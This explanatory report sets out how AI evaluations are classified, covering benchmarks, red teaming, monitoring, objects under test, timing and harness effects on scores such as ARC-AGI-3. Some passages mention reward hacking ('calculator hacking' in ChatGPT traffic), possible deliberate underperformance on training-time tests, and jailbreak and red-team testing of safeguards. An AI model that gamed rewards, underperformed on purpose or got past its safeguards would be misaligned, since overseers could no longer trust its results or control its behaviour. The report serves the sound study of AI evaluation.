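# How AI evaluations are classified, and why no standard taxonomy exists

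## What counts as an AI evaluation, and what a classification should do

An AI evaluation is a structured procedure that produces evidence about the behaviour or effects of an AI model or system, so that somebody can make a decision or support a claim. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, and companies evaluate them before buying. Regulators and academic groups also run evaluations. Evaluators come from machine learning, software testing, psychology, security and the social sciences, and they use terms from their own fields. They have no agreed scheme for classifying evaluations, so people may use the same name for different procedures or call a single procedure by several names.

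Evaluations of a single model can use very different procedures. In March 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The safety document for the release, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), reports a score of 62.6% on HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own marking scheme. It also reports how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety rules, in the worst case. OpenAI derived this test from red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a model on purpose. In a third evaluation, done after launch, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had another model read real ChatGPT conversations and label the final reply in each for 20 kinds of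 misbehaviour. "Calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning reward in training by a route the designers did not intend), occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. They had forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 before they looked at those conversations.

These results cannot substitute for one another. A good average mark on health questions does not show how often calculator hacking occurs, and a rate measured among ordinary users is little evidence of what a determined attacker could extract. Yet people in the field call all three procedures evaluations.

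### Evaluation and the terms around it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, built to make results comparable across models. Running it on a particular model to answer a question is an evaluation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, defining evaluation as the systematic assessment of a model's behaviour in context and a benchmark as the standard tasks and metrics that make such assessments comparable. A benchmark's value depends on constant conditions, which, as *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) explains, allow a tester to attribute differences in score to the models themselves. But conditions can easily vary. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of attacks on web applications, it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure problems, and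 it withheld the applications' source code. Anyone comparing that score with another laboratory's would first have to check which challenges and settings that laboratory used.

Red teaming is a structured, adversarial search for flaws. A human red-teamer reads each reply before choosing the next attack, so sessions differ from model to model. The main product is a collection of failures. OpenAI red-teamed GPT-5.5 for advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities before releasing it in April 2026, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Burden and colleagues point out that failing to find flaws does not mean a system is safe to deploy.

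Outside experts sometimes test how much a model can do, rather than red-teaming it to find ways to make it fail. Irregular, a security laboratory, gave a near-final version of GPT-5.4 a suite of hacking challenges, allowing up to 1,000 turns for each and using techniques chosen to get the model's best performance. OpenAI reports average success rates of 88% on simulated network attacks and 48% on evading detection.

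Red teaming also becomes benchmarking once testers record the attacks that worked and replay them on the next model. The jailbreak test for GPT-5.4 has features of both, since OpenAI used it to compare three models but its attacker adapts during the conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, likewise compares that model with its predecessor on challenging requests from production and from human red teaming.

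In accounting and quality management, an audit is an independent check against criteria fixed in advance, such as a law, a standard or a company's own policy. It ends in a finding on whether somebody has met those criteria. An auditor may use evaluations as evidence, along with documents and interviews. AI researchers often use the word "audit" more loosely. Williams and colleagues, for example, "audit" conversations with an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. There the developer examines its own model, and the search is useful because nobody has fixed in advance what it should find.

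Monitoring means measuring a system while it is in use, either continuously or repeatedly. It can pick up things nobody had designed a test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a check of ChatGPT traffic that included the word "goblin" only because a safety researcher had noticed it a few times. Use of the word had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it especially common among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality.

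Practitioners have not settled how monitoring differs from an audit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on the subject in 2025, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the difference among the questions that attendees left open. One workable answer is that monitoring produces a series of measurements, with or without a verdict, while an audit produces a verdict as of a certain date and may use monitoring records to reach it.

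The last term, test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), comes from engineering. Testing means running the system, and evaluation means judging the results. Verification checks whether the system meets its written specification, while validation checks whether it serves its intended use in its real setting. A system that meets a bad specification can therefore pass verification and still fail validation. Burden and colleagues reserve the term TEVV for work in the tradition of formal software verification, which seeks guarantees or bounds on behaviour and deals mostly with fields such as autonomous driving. They counted 10 such papers, about 8% of their survey. Rao and colleagues use the term for repeated checks on deployed AI systems in general, which makes it close to a synonym for evaluation.

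### A disputed boundary

Burden and colleagues define AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and how they affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use. They take this definition to exclude mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, and concentrate on work that measures behaviour directly. The definition does not require this exclusion, because knowledge of a model's inner workings may, as they acknowledge, help someone anticipate its behaviour. They also exclude studies of how people react to AI systems, but include trials that measure what people achieve with an AI assistant.

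Rao and colleagues define monitoring by the stage in a system's life, as any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in operation. They list evaluation as one form of monitoring. A log of server downtime therefore qualifies, although downtime is hardly a behavioural property in the other sense. A single benchmark run on a live product also qualifies, because the definition doesn't require repetition. They exclude measurements of the wider AI ecosystem, such as adoption rates.

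Some procedures are hard to classify under either definition. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI measured how well a second model could detect safety-relevant properties of GPT-5.4's behaviour from that text alone. The test is technically behavioural because the model produces the text, but the tester wants to learn what lies behind the answer, as interpretability researchers do. A pilot by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is hard to classify for a different reason. Anthropic analysed about 250,000 coding conversations for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and chose a period spanning a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after. A monitoring team might use the same data, but a finding about how people changed their habits is about users, and only indirectly about the model.

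Defining an evaluation by the evidence it yields about behaviour or effects makes most borderline cases easier to decide. A probe of a model's internals counts when somebody uses it to support a claim about what the model will do, but not when the aim is only to understand the mechanism. A change in users' habits counts if the investigator can attribute it to the model. The drawback is that the same measurement may be an evaluation in one document and not in another, depending on the claim it is used to support.

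### Taxonomies, typologies and trees

Methodologists usually take the difference between a taxonomy and a typology from the sociologist Kenneth Bailey's *Typologies and Taxonomies* (1994). A typology is conceptual, and its author chooses the dimensions that matter, lists the possible values of each and makes a cell for every combination. A taxonomy is empirical, and its author collects cases and groups the similar ones. An empty cell in a typology may point to a possible evaluation that nobody has carried out. A taxonomy contains only groups for which somebody found cases, though it may reveal a group that nobody expected.

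AI researchers commonly use "taxonomy" for either, and actual projects mix the two. Burden and colleagues chose a set of dimensions, labelled more than 125 papers on them, and then mapped the papers by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of two papers' combined labels that they share. The clusters on the map correspond to the six "paradigms" they propose. Rao and colleagues started with statements from 87 papers and from their workshops, sorted them into categories, and revised the categories as they went.

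A classification can also take different shapes. Many people picture a taxonomy as a tree, like the classification of animals, in which each item sits on one branch and each branch splits further. A classification can instead be a set of independent dimensions, which librarians call faceted classification. Every item then receives one value on each dimension, and no dimension comes first. Suppose evaluations differ by object (three values), timing (two values) and data source (three values, one of which is "real traffic"). A full tree that splits in that order needs 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 end branches. Real traffic appears on six of them, so a reader who wants every evaluation based on it must search six places. Independent dimensions need only 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 values to describe the same 18 combinations.

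Someone who classifies evaluations in a tree may also leave out branches that seem impossible, such as pre-deployment evaluations that use real conversations. OpenAI ran one before releasing GPT-5.4. It took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used the results to estimate how often the new model would misbehave in use.

### Four tests of a classification

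Bailey requires the classes in any classification to be mutually exclusive and to cover every case. In practice, it also matters whether different people apply the scheme in the same way and whether the scheme is useful for a stated purpose.

The first test, exclusion, applies within each dimension, and it often fails because the classifier has chosen too large a unit. Burden and colleagues classify whole papers, allow a paper several values on one dimension and count papers that bridge two paradigms twice; the shares in their summary add up to about 104%. Using smaller units helps. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4's cyber safety on de-identified production data and synthetic data, and reported the results separately. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the share of acceptable replies rose from 0.966 to 0.978 on production data but fell from 0.993 to 0.987 on synthetic data. Treating these as two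 evaluations gives each a single data source and keeps the opposite changes visible.

Coverage means that every evaluation fits somewhere in the classification. Adding an "other" category guarantees this, so a better test is how many evaluations end up there and whether awkward cases fit anywhere else. NIST's procedure is a reasonable model. It asked attendees of its largest workshop to devise their own categories before they saw the official draft, and then to identify what the draft lacked and where it was redundant.

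Agreement requires that two people working separately give the same evaluation the same value. The raw percentage of matches can overstate agreement when most evaluations fall into one category. If two people each sort the same 100 evaluations into "before deployment" and "after", and each put 80 in the first group, they might agree on 90. But if they sorted at random in those proportions, they would still be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Burden and colleagues found one of their own distinctions blurry, that between reporting average performance and reporting performance as a function of features such as task difficulty, and they acknowledge that such ambiguities can lead raters to disagree.

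A scheme can meet all of these criteria and still not be useful. Burden and colleagues recorded whether each test required a system to pick an answer or produce one, and found that this did not help to tell their paradigms apart. Usefulness also depends on the user's question. Developers and regulators who speak of "capability evaluations" often want to know whether a model is safe to deploy, as Burden and colleagues note, while a firm that adopts AI uses the phrase to ask whether a system can take over a given task. Reuel and colleagues had to choose a scheme for studying how developers and outsiders report on social impacts, a field in which they found no widely accepted taxonomy. They rejected some schemes as too detailed to apply and others as too coarse or too narrow, and chose one with seven categories that they could score across 186 release reports and 248 later sources.

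### The four dimensions

The GPT-5.4 evaluations differ along four dimensions. The object is what the evaluator tested: a model alone, a system built around it, or an application for particular users. Timing is whether the test took place before or after the system went into use. The construct is the property the evaluator claims to have measured, which has to be inferred from behaviour because it can't be observed directly. The data source is where the test inputs came from: real traffic, human-designed tasks, or program-generated material.

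| Evaluation of GPT-5.4 | Object | Timing | Construct | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Model | Before release | Quality and safety of health answers | Conversations made for the test |
| Jailbreak test | Model | Before release | Resistance to attack | Scenarios derived from red teaming |
| Review of ChatGPT conversations | System | After release | Tendency to misbehave in ordinary use | Real traffic |

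Even here, the entry in the last row is debatable. A strict reader might enter "model", because the graders in the ChatGPT review labelled only the final reply, which the model wrote. But it did so inside a product, with ChatGPT's instructions and tools in place, and Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between that environment and their simulation of it.

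## The object under test: model, system, application or the people using it

Nobody can test a model on its own, because even a researcher who has downloaded its parameters needs software to run them, a prompt format and a limit on reply length. Any of these can change the score, so it is common to be unsure whether an evaluation measured a model or a system, as with the ChatGPT review. To settle the question, an evaluator has to state what the result is about, and then how much of the surrounding software and settings counts as part of it.

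### Six possible objects

The smallest object is a component, one part of a larger product, such as a filter that blocks harmful replies or a search step that fetches documents for a model. The model is the trained part that turns inputs into outputs, considered apart from any product. A system is a model plus the standing instructions, tools, memory, filters and interface used with it. An application is a system set up for a particular purpose and group of users, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. Evaluators can also study people and AI working together, or the effects of AI on a society.

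Other writers define these terms differently. Reuel and colleagues use "AI system" for a model situated in an application context, which is close to what "application" means here. The difference matters when someone tests a general coding agent that no customer has yet configured, because under the definitions used here it is a system but not an application. The distinction between model and system also matters legally. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems, as El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*.

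Adding a single component can substantially change a comparison between models. In the launch post for its newest flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports results from an internal test of safety in computer use, on which lower scores are better. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, scored 22.0% and Astra scored 2.4%. When OpenAI added Auto-review, a safeguard that can deny an action the model proposes, the scores fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. Someone comparing the models alone would report a ninefold difference, while a buyer choosing between the two protected systems would see a difference of a little over twofold. Neither pair of scores measures Auto-review on its own, which would require giving it a fixed set of acceptable and unacceptable actions and counting its mistakes.

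### Identity conditions

An evaluation result is about a definite system only if other people could tell whether they had the same system. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) use the term "identity conditions", taken from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, for the facts that single out the system under evaluation. These include its name and version, its architecture and parameters where the developer discloses them, and whether it is a foundation model or a version fine-tuned for some use. They list the conditions that may vary between evaluations under a separate heading, operational context. These include the means of access (a raw programming interface or a chat assistant), any tools or memory, the budget of tokens or queries, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

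This division between identity and context suits a claim about a model. If the tester switches off web browsing, the model stays the same and only its circumstances change. But if the claim is about a system, browsing is part of that system, so switching it off produces a different one. An evaluator therefore has to choose the object before sorting the facts into identity and context. For an application, the identifying facts also include the company's documents, its rules and perhaps its users.

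A product name is a poor guide to what was tested. In its notes to the Astra results, OpenAI explains that "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in its programming interface, in its coding product Codex and in ChatGPT Work, and that the version in ordinary ChatGPT chat differs slightly. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through the programming interface, and warns that ChatGPT may answer differently because its instructions and tools differ. The single column headed "GPT-6 Astra" also covers several configurations. Each score is the best the model achieved at any level of reasoning effort, and for one coding benchmark OpenAI gave Astra a message resembling part of the instructions it receives in Codex.

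Much smaller details can also affect scores. El Filali and Bedar treat prompt formats and inference settings as part of what an evaluator measures, and point out that a model trained with a particular chat template may fail dramatically when given raw text. With agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools, the starting state of the files also matters. If the task description leaves out a file path that the grader later expects, the score depends on whether the agent guessed it. Even when a tester holds all of this constant, scores will vary somewhat between runs because models generate text partly at random, and Carro and colleagues recommend reporting that variation too.

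### From an invented fact to a wrong refund

Hallucination, the invention of false information, takes different forms depending on the object under test. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, guidance that Singapore's AI Safety Institute published in July 2026, gives these examples: a general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may make up a refund policy, and a more autonomous agent may process the wrong refund.

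The standard for a correct answer differs in each case. A tester can check the answer to the historical question against a reference book. The refund policy exists only in the company's own documents, so a model tested alone has no access to it, and a good score on general factual questions is weak evidence about the chatbot. If the chatbot's search step fetches last year's policy, the customer gets a wrong answer even when the model reports that policy accurately. The agent can also state the policy correctly but pay the wrong amount, or claim to have paid when it has not. To catch these errors, a tester has to check the payment record as well as the conversation.

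Most of the institute's advice on testing systems follows from these differences. Evaluators should reach the system the way its users do, with the same filters and services in place, and should reproduce any memory of earlier sessions that could influence its behaviour. They should also reproduce the responses of outside tools faithfully, while isolating the test from live services. These last two requirements conflict when, for example, an agent that issues refunds needs a payment system to act on and the tester can hardly use the real one. The institute suggests a stand-in that reproduces the tool's outputs, so the quality of the result depends on how closely the stand-in matches the real tool.

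The test data change too. For a system that writes medical documentation, the institute recommends testing with summaries of meetings between clinicians and patients rather than multiple-choice questions. It also says test cases should cover malicious as well as ordinary users, and indirect as well as explicit requests. Scoring depends on how the system works. If an agent has a prescribed workflow, the evaluator can check whether it called its tools in the right order. An open-ended agent may reach the goal in a different way, so it is more informative to check the end state, such as whether the agent updated the file correctly.

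Setting a pass mark is harder, because no universal standard exists for systems with such different purposes. The institute suggests that evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and retest until the developers have removed them. Where no absolute limit makes sense, it suggests comparing the system with its earlier versions, human performance or similar systems in the same field.

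But the institute also acknowledges that system results depend heavily on context and are difficult to compare across deployments, which weakens the last of those comparisons. Two banks might each test a chatbot against their own policies and report 95% and 90%, and the gap could exist only because one bank wrote harder questions. Comparing a system with its own earlier version avoids the problem as long as the tests stay the same. The institute calls for shared reporting standards for comparisons between organisations, and lists the lack of them among the remaining gaps.

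### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation published two very different scores for the model on the same benchmark. The foundation had introduced this benchmark in March in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline.

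GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context management designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

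| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published headline scores come from different reasoning efforts, maximum and high, as well as different harnesses. At high effort on both harnesses, the gap is 45 points. The table also shows that the effect of one identity condition can depend on another. Reasoning effort changes the score by as much as 45 points on the Standard harness and by about three on the other. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be noise.

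According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. The foundation now reports both, with labels, and says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

OpenAI's launch post states that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%. A footnote adds that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance, and that these changes do not specifically target the benchmark. The same results table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

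OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs ChatGPT and Codex that way. If so, a harness that treats all models alike may still handicap some more than others.

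ARC Prize originally had a good reason to keep custom harnesses off its official leaderboard. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system for the task. In testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This objection applies less to OpenAI's settings, which are general features with no strategy for any game.

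Both scores describe systems. Astra scored 62.7% in a very plain system, and that result supports a claim about the model mainly by comparison, because other models faced the same interface. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's context management. The Next Web notes that any developer can call those features, so its claim that an assembled system earned the score while the thing on sale is a model seems only half right. The 99.9% is the more useful figure for a developer who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools, but it is a poor basis for ranking Astra above a model that had no comparable help. The Next Web also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level, so the benchmark may no longer separate the best systems.

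The comparison with people applies to only one of these systems, Astra with the Provider Adapter, which used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. The foundation treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. In this harness, the object under test changes during the test as Astra writes new tools. It seems most sensible to count the environment where the code runs as part of the system, and the programs as the model's output.

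### When people are part of the object

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study, a controlled comparison of people who have access to AI with people who do not. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked independently on five tasks that together model a procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and large language models. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

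On the main measure, completion of the three core tasks, four of the 77 participants with AI access succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both rates were far below the 40.4% and 18.8% that the researchers had assumed when they chose the sample size. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that participants with AI access succeeded on a typical task about 1.4 times as often as those without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore neither shows a benefit nor rules out a moderate one, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

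This trial tests people with access to AI models, rather than a particular model or system. Participants could switch freely among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and two new releases, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were added during the study. Participants also chose what to ask and what to believe, and combined the answers with other material. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The main analysis included everyone assigned to a group, even those who dropped out, so the 5.2% figure also covers participants who had access to the models but hardly used them.

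The researchers measured the effect of giving a certain kind of person access to AI in a certain setting. The conditions that identify this effect are therefore different, and include the participants' experience, the four hours of training in using language models that both groups received, and what the comparison group could look up. The result could have been quite different with the same models if the participants had been trained biologists. Carro and colleagues leave such studies out of their framework because the investigators treat AI assistance as an "intervention" and measure its effect, usually on human subjects.

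Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should evaluate human–AI teams much more often. They cite Bansal and colleagues' finding that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the team less useful, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong. If that is right, adding up separate tests of a team's members does not show how good the team is. A team evaluation still differs from an uplift study. The 5.2% figure alone describes how people with AI access performed, whereas uplift is the difference between that figure and 6.6%.

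Kulveit and colleagues also describe tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing a biological weapon, as essentially evaluations of a human–AI team. The worry behind these tests is what a person could do with a model's help, but the tests often involve no such person. When a model answers virology questions by itself, the evaluator has to assume what a person would do with the answers.

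Trials with real people are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers. Developers would screen basic capabilities with standalone benchmarks, use substitutes for team evaluation while refining a design, and save trials with real participants mostly for systems close to deployment. One possible substitute is a model that simulates the human partner, in which case the object under test is two models talking to each other. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated people probably show too little fatigue, bias and variety, and would not let simulations replace real participants.

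People can be part of the object under test even when nobody recruited them. Anthropic's Economic Index reports on how people use Claude, including the length of the tasks they complete with it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that such figures implicitly measure a person and an AI together, because users pick tasks that suit the AI, correct its output and do some of the work themselves.

### Weidinger's three layers and the reach of society

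In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues extended safety evaluation beyond the technology. They proposed three layers of evaluation (capability, human interaction and systemic impact) and argued that evaluators need all three to assess a risk such as misinformation. A capability test can indicate how likely a system is to produce false statements. Human interaction evaluations examine whether people believe those statements, and systemic impact evaluations examine what happens to public debate.

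Later researchers have both reused the scheme and departed from it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among people who label data, adopts the layers with slight rewording. It places outputs, training data and other technical parts in the first layer, as early signs of harm but not sufficient evidence of it. Reuel and colleagues took their seven categories from a scheme by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, which separates properties of a model that do not depend on its deployment from effects on people and society. They put bias in the first group, while admitting that it depends on context, because skewed associations in a model are a useful early sign. They also put the carbon emissions of training there, which is odd because emissions do not fit well under any of the six objects and depend on how a developer made the model, not on what it does.

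Weidinger's capability layer is too coarse to separate some of the cases above. It covers both of Astra's scores, the invented historical fact and the wrong refund. The laboratory trial clearly belongs to the human interaction layer. A test of a refund chatbot with scripted customers falls somewhere between the two layers, because the purpose and setting are real but no actual customer takes part.

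Society is the hardest of these objects to define. It has no fixed version to test, and an evaluator can rarely withhold AI from half of it to measure the effect. If trust in public media fell over two years in which several companies released new models, even a well-supported finding that AI had contributed would not be about any one model.

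## When an evaluation takes place

Evaluators usually describe timing with two labels, pre-deployment and post-deployment. People use these labels to answer two different questions: whether the system has reached its users, and whether the developer has already added safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its replies. These are separate measures of timing, because a test can come before one of these events and after the other.

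### Release and safeguards

*Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates two kinds of evaluation by when they take place. A maximal capability evaluation is meant to find the most a model can do in a dangerous field before the developer adds protective measures. Testers usually run it after the developer has trained the model to follow instructions, when the model performs best, and they may fine-tune the model further or give it extra tools. A safeguard evaluation measures what harmful capability remains once the protections are in place, mainly by trying different prompts. The forum recommends repeating this evaluation whenever the developer changes the mix of training data or the protections, fine-tunes the model again, adds a tool or builds the model into a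 larger system.

Both kinds count as pre-deployment in the forum's scheme, but their results describe different risks. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 70 of 100 dangerous biology questions before safeguards are added and to 3 afterwards. The first figure indicates the risk from a thief who copies the model and removes its safeguards, and the second indicates the risk from an ordinary customer. Someone who knows only that a "pre-deployment evaluation" produced a score of 3% can't tell which risk it describes. According to a later Frontier Model Forum report on outside testing (2025), developers' safety frameworks typically separate the two, with capabilities assessed first and mitigations second.

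The two clocks can also run independently, and all four combinations occur.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Maximal capability test of a new model | Jailbreak test of the finished product |
| After release | Test of a downloadable model after somebody has removed its safety training | Retest of a live product after the developer adds a tool |

The lower left cell shows that people can remove safeguards as well as add them. It is also becoming less clear when a model has no safeguards at all. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training, on the grounds that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve. If a developer monitors a model throughout training, no test takes place before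 the first safeguard is in place, so the evaluator has to say which safeguards were active.

Release can happen more than once too. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes providers, who make a general-purpose model available to others, from deployers, who build it into a product or use it in their own work. A shop that tests its new chatbot before launch may be using a model that has been on sale for a year. The test is pre-deployment for the application but post-deployment for the model, so its date is little help in classifying it until the evaluator has specified which of the two is being evaluated.

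### From training to the latest update

Each stage of an AI system's life lets evaluators observe something they could not observe before. The idea of evaluating a system throughout its life is not new. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), a US government agency's summary of public comments, records strong support for independent evaluation during design, development and deployment. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) matches evaluations to stages of development and to the organisations involved in them.

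During training, developers can look for early signs of an unusual jump in ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) describes how they can measure perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of a text) on scientific or technical documents, or run existing benchmarks on the unfinished model. If the results differ greatly from the pattern of earlier models, developers have time to tighten security for the rest of the training run. Surprisingly low results also deserve attention, since the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming. This early evidence is fairly weak, because some benchmarks reveal little until the developer has fine-tuned the model, and a partly trained model's final capabilities are hard to predict.

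Once the model can follow instructions, testers can look for the upper limit of its capabilities before safeguards obscure it. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, testers can't tell whether it could have answered, but they can find out with a version that doesn't refuse. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparing a new model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing whether it has a particular skill without which it couldn't cause serious harm can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results need investigation.

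Once safeguards are in place but before release, testers can check whether the safeguards stop the attacks the testers have thought of. If the safeguards fail, the developer can still decide not to release the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) accepts that tests at this stage catch some kinds of failure, but argues that they cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social and technical settings, and that pressure to release quickly makes this problem worse.

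Internal use is often the first stage at which a model's tasks come from people who need the work done. Employees give the model long assignments and real files, and notice problems that test authors did not anticipate. This stage can begin before the release tests are complete. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its employees widely used its Mythos model during the later part of development.

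In a limited release, selected outsiders use the model. They may be red-teamers, trusted partners or participants in a controlled comparison of two versions, and the developer may limit how much each person can use it. The developer can see how people who did not build the model use it. But trusted partners are unlikely to use the model as criminals would, so a limited release without incidents is only weak evidence about misuse.

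After general release, people use a system more and in more varied ways, so rare problems are more likely to appear. Calculator hacking occurs at a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 conversations, so someone who read 1,000 random conversations would have only about a 30% chance of seeing a case. Some problems are also visible only where people use the system. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work after launch between developers, who track technical stability and drift (gradual change in how the system performs), and the organisations that adopt a product. For a tool that clinicians use, the adopting organisation checks whether it is safe within their workflow.

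After an update, an evaluator can run the same test on the old and new versions and attribute a difference in results to the update. Updates can also make earlier results obsolete. A refund chatbot that could only give advice presents new risks once its developer connects it to a payment service, even if the model is the same.

### NIST's account of the period after deployment

In their March 2026 report for NIST on monitoring, Rao and colleagues define post-deployment as the period after an AI system goes into "at least partial working operation in production or application". Their definition doesn't require public release, so it includes a trial in one hospital department and a coding agent that only the developer's own engineers use.

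The researchers drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, then also had three language models propose categories from the abstracts. Workshops followed in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people. The collection of papers had grown to 87 by the time two reviewers sorted excerpts from it, along with the attendees' statements, into six categories of monitoring.

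| Category | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides a consistent service |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines |
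| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Most of them, including security and compliance, describe properties that people can also test before deployment, so the scheme distinguishes evaluations more by what they measure than by when they take place. Functionality is a partial exception, because an evaluator needs an earlier measurement for comparison to claim that a system "continues" to work. Workshop attendees listed the lack of such baselines, and of thresholds for acting on a change, among the gaps in current practice.

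Security appeared in a larger share of the papers than of the workshop statements, while human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That seems plausible, although a count of statements measures what people chose to discuss, not how much monitoring they do.

They found more broadly that best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring are all still at an early stage. Attendees asked how often to monitor and which measures could carry over from pre-deployment testing. Carrying measures over is difficult partly because live traffic lacks the correct answers that normally come with a benchmark. Someone has to supply those answers, which may arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. The literature also doesn't establish what should trigger a re-evaluation, or whether evaluators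 should stop testing a model once its developer withdraws it or more powerful models appear.

### A model used only by its developer

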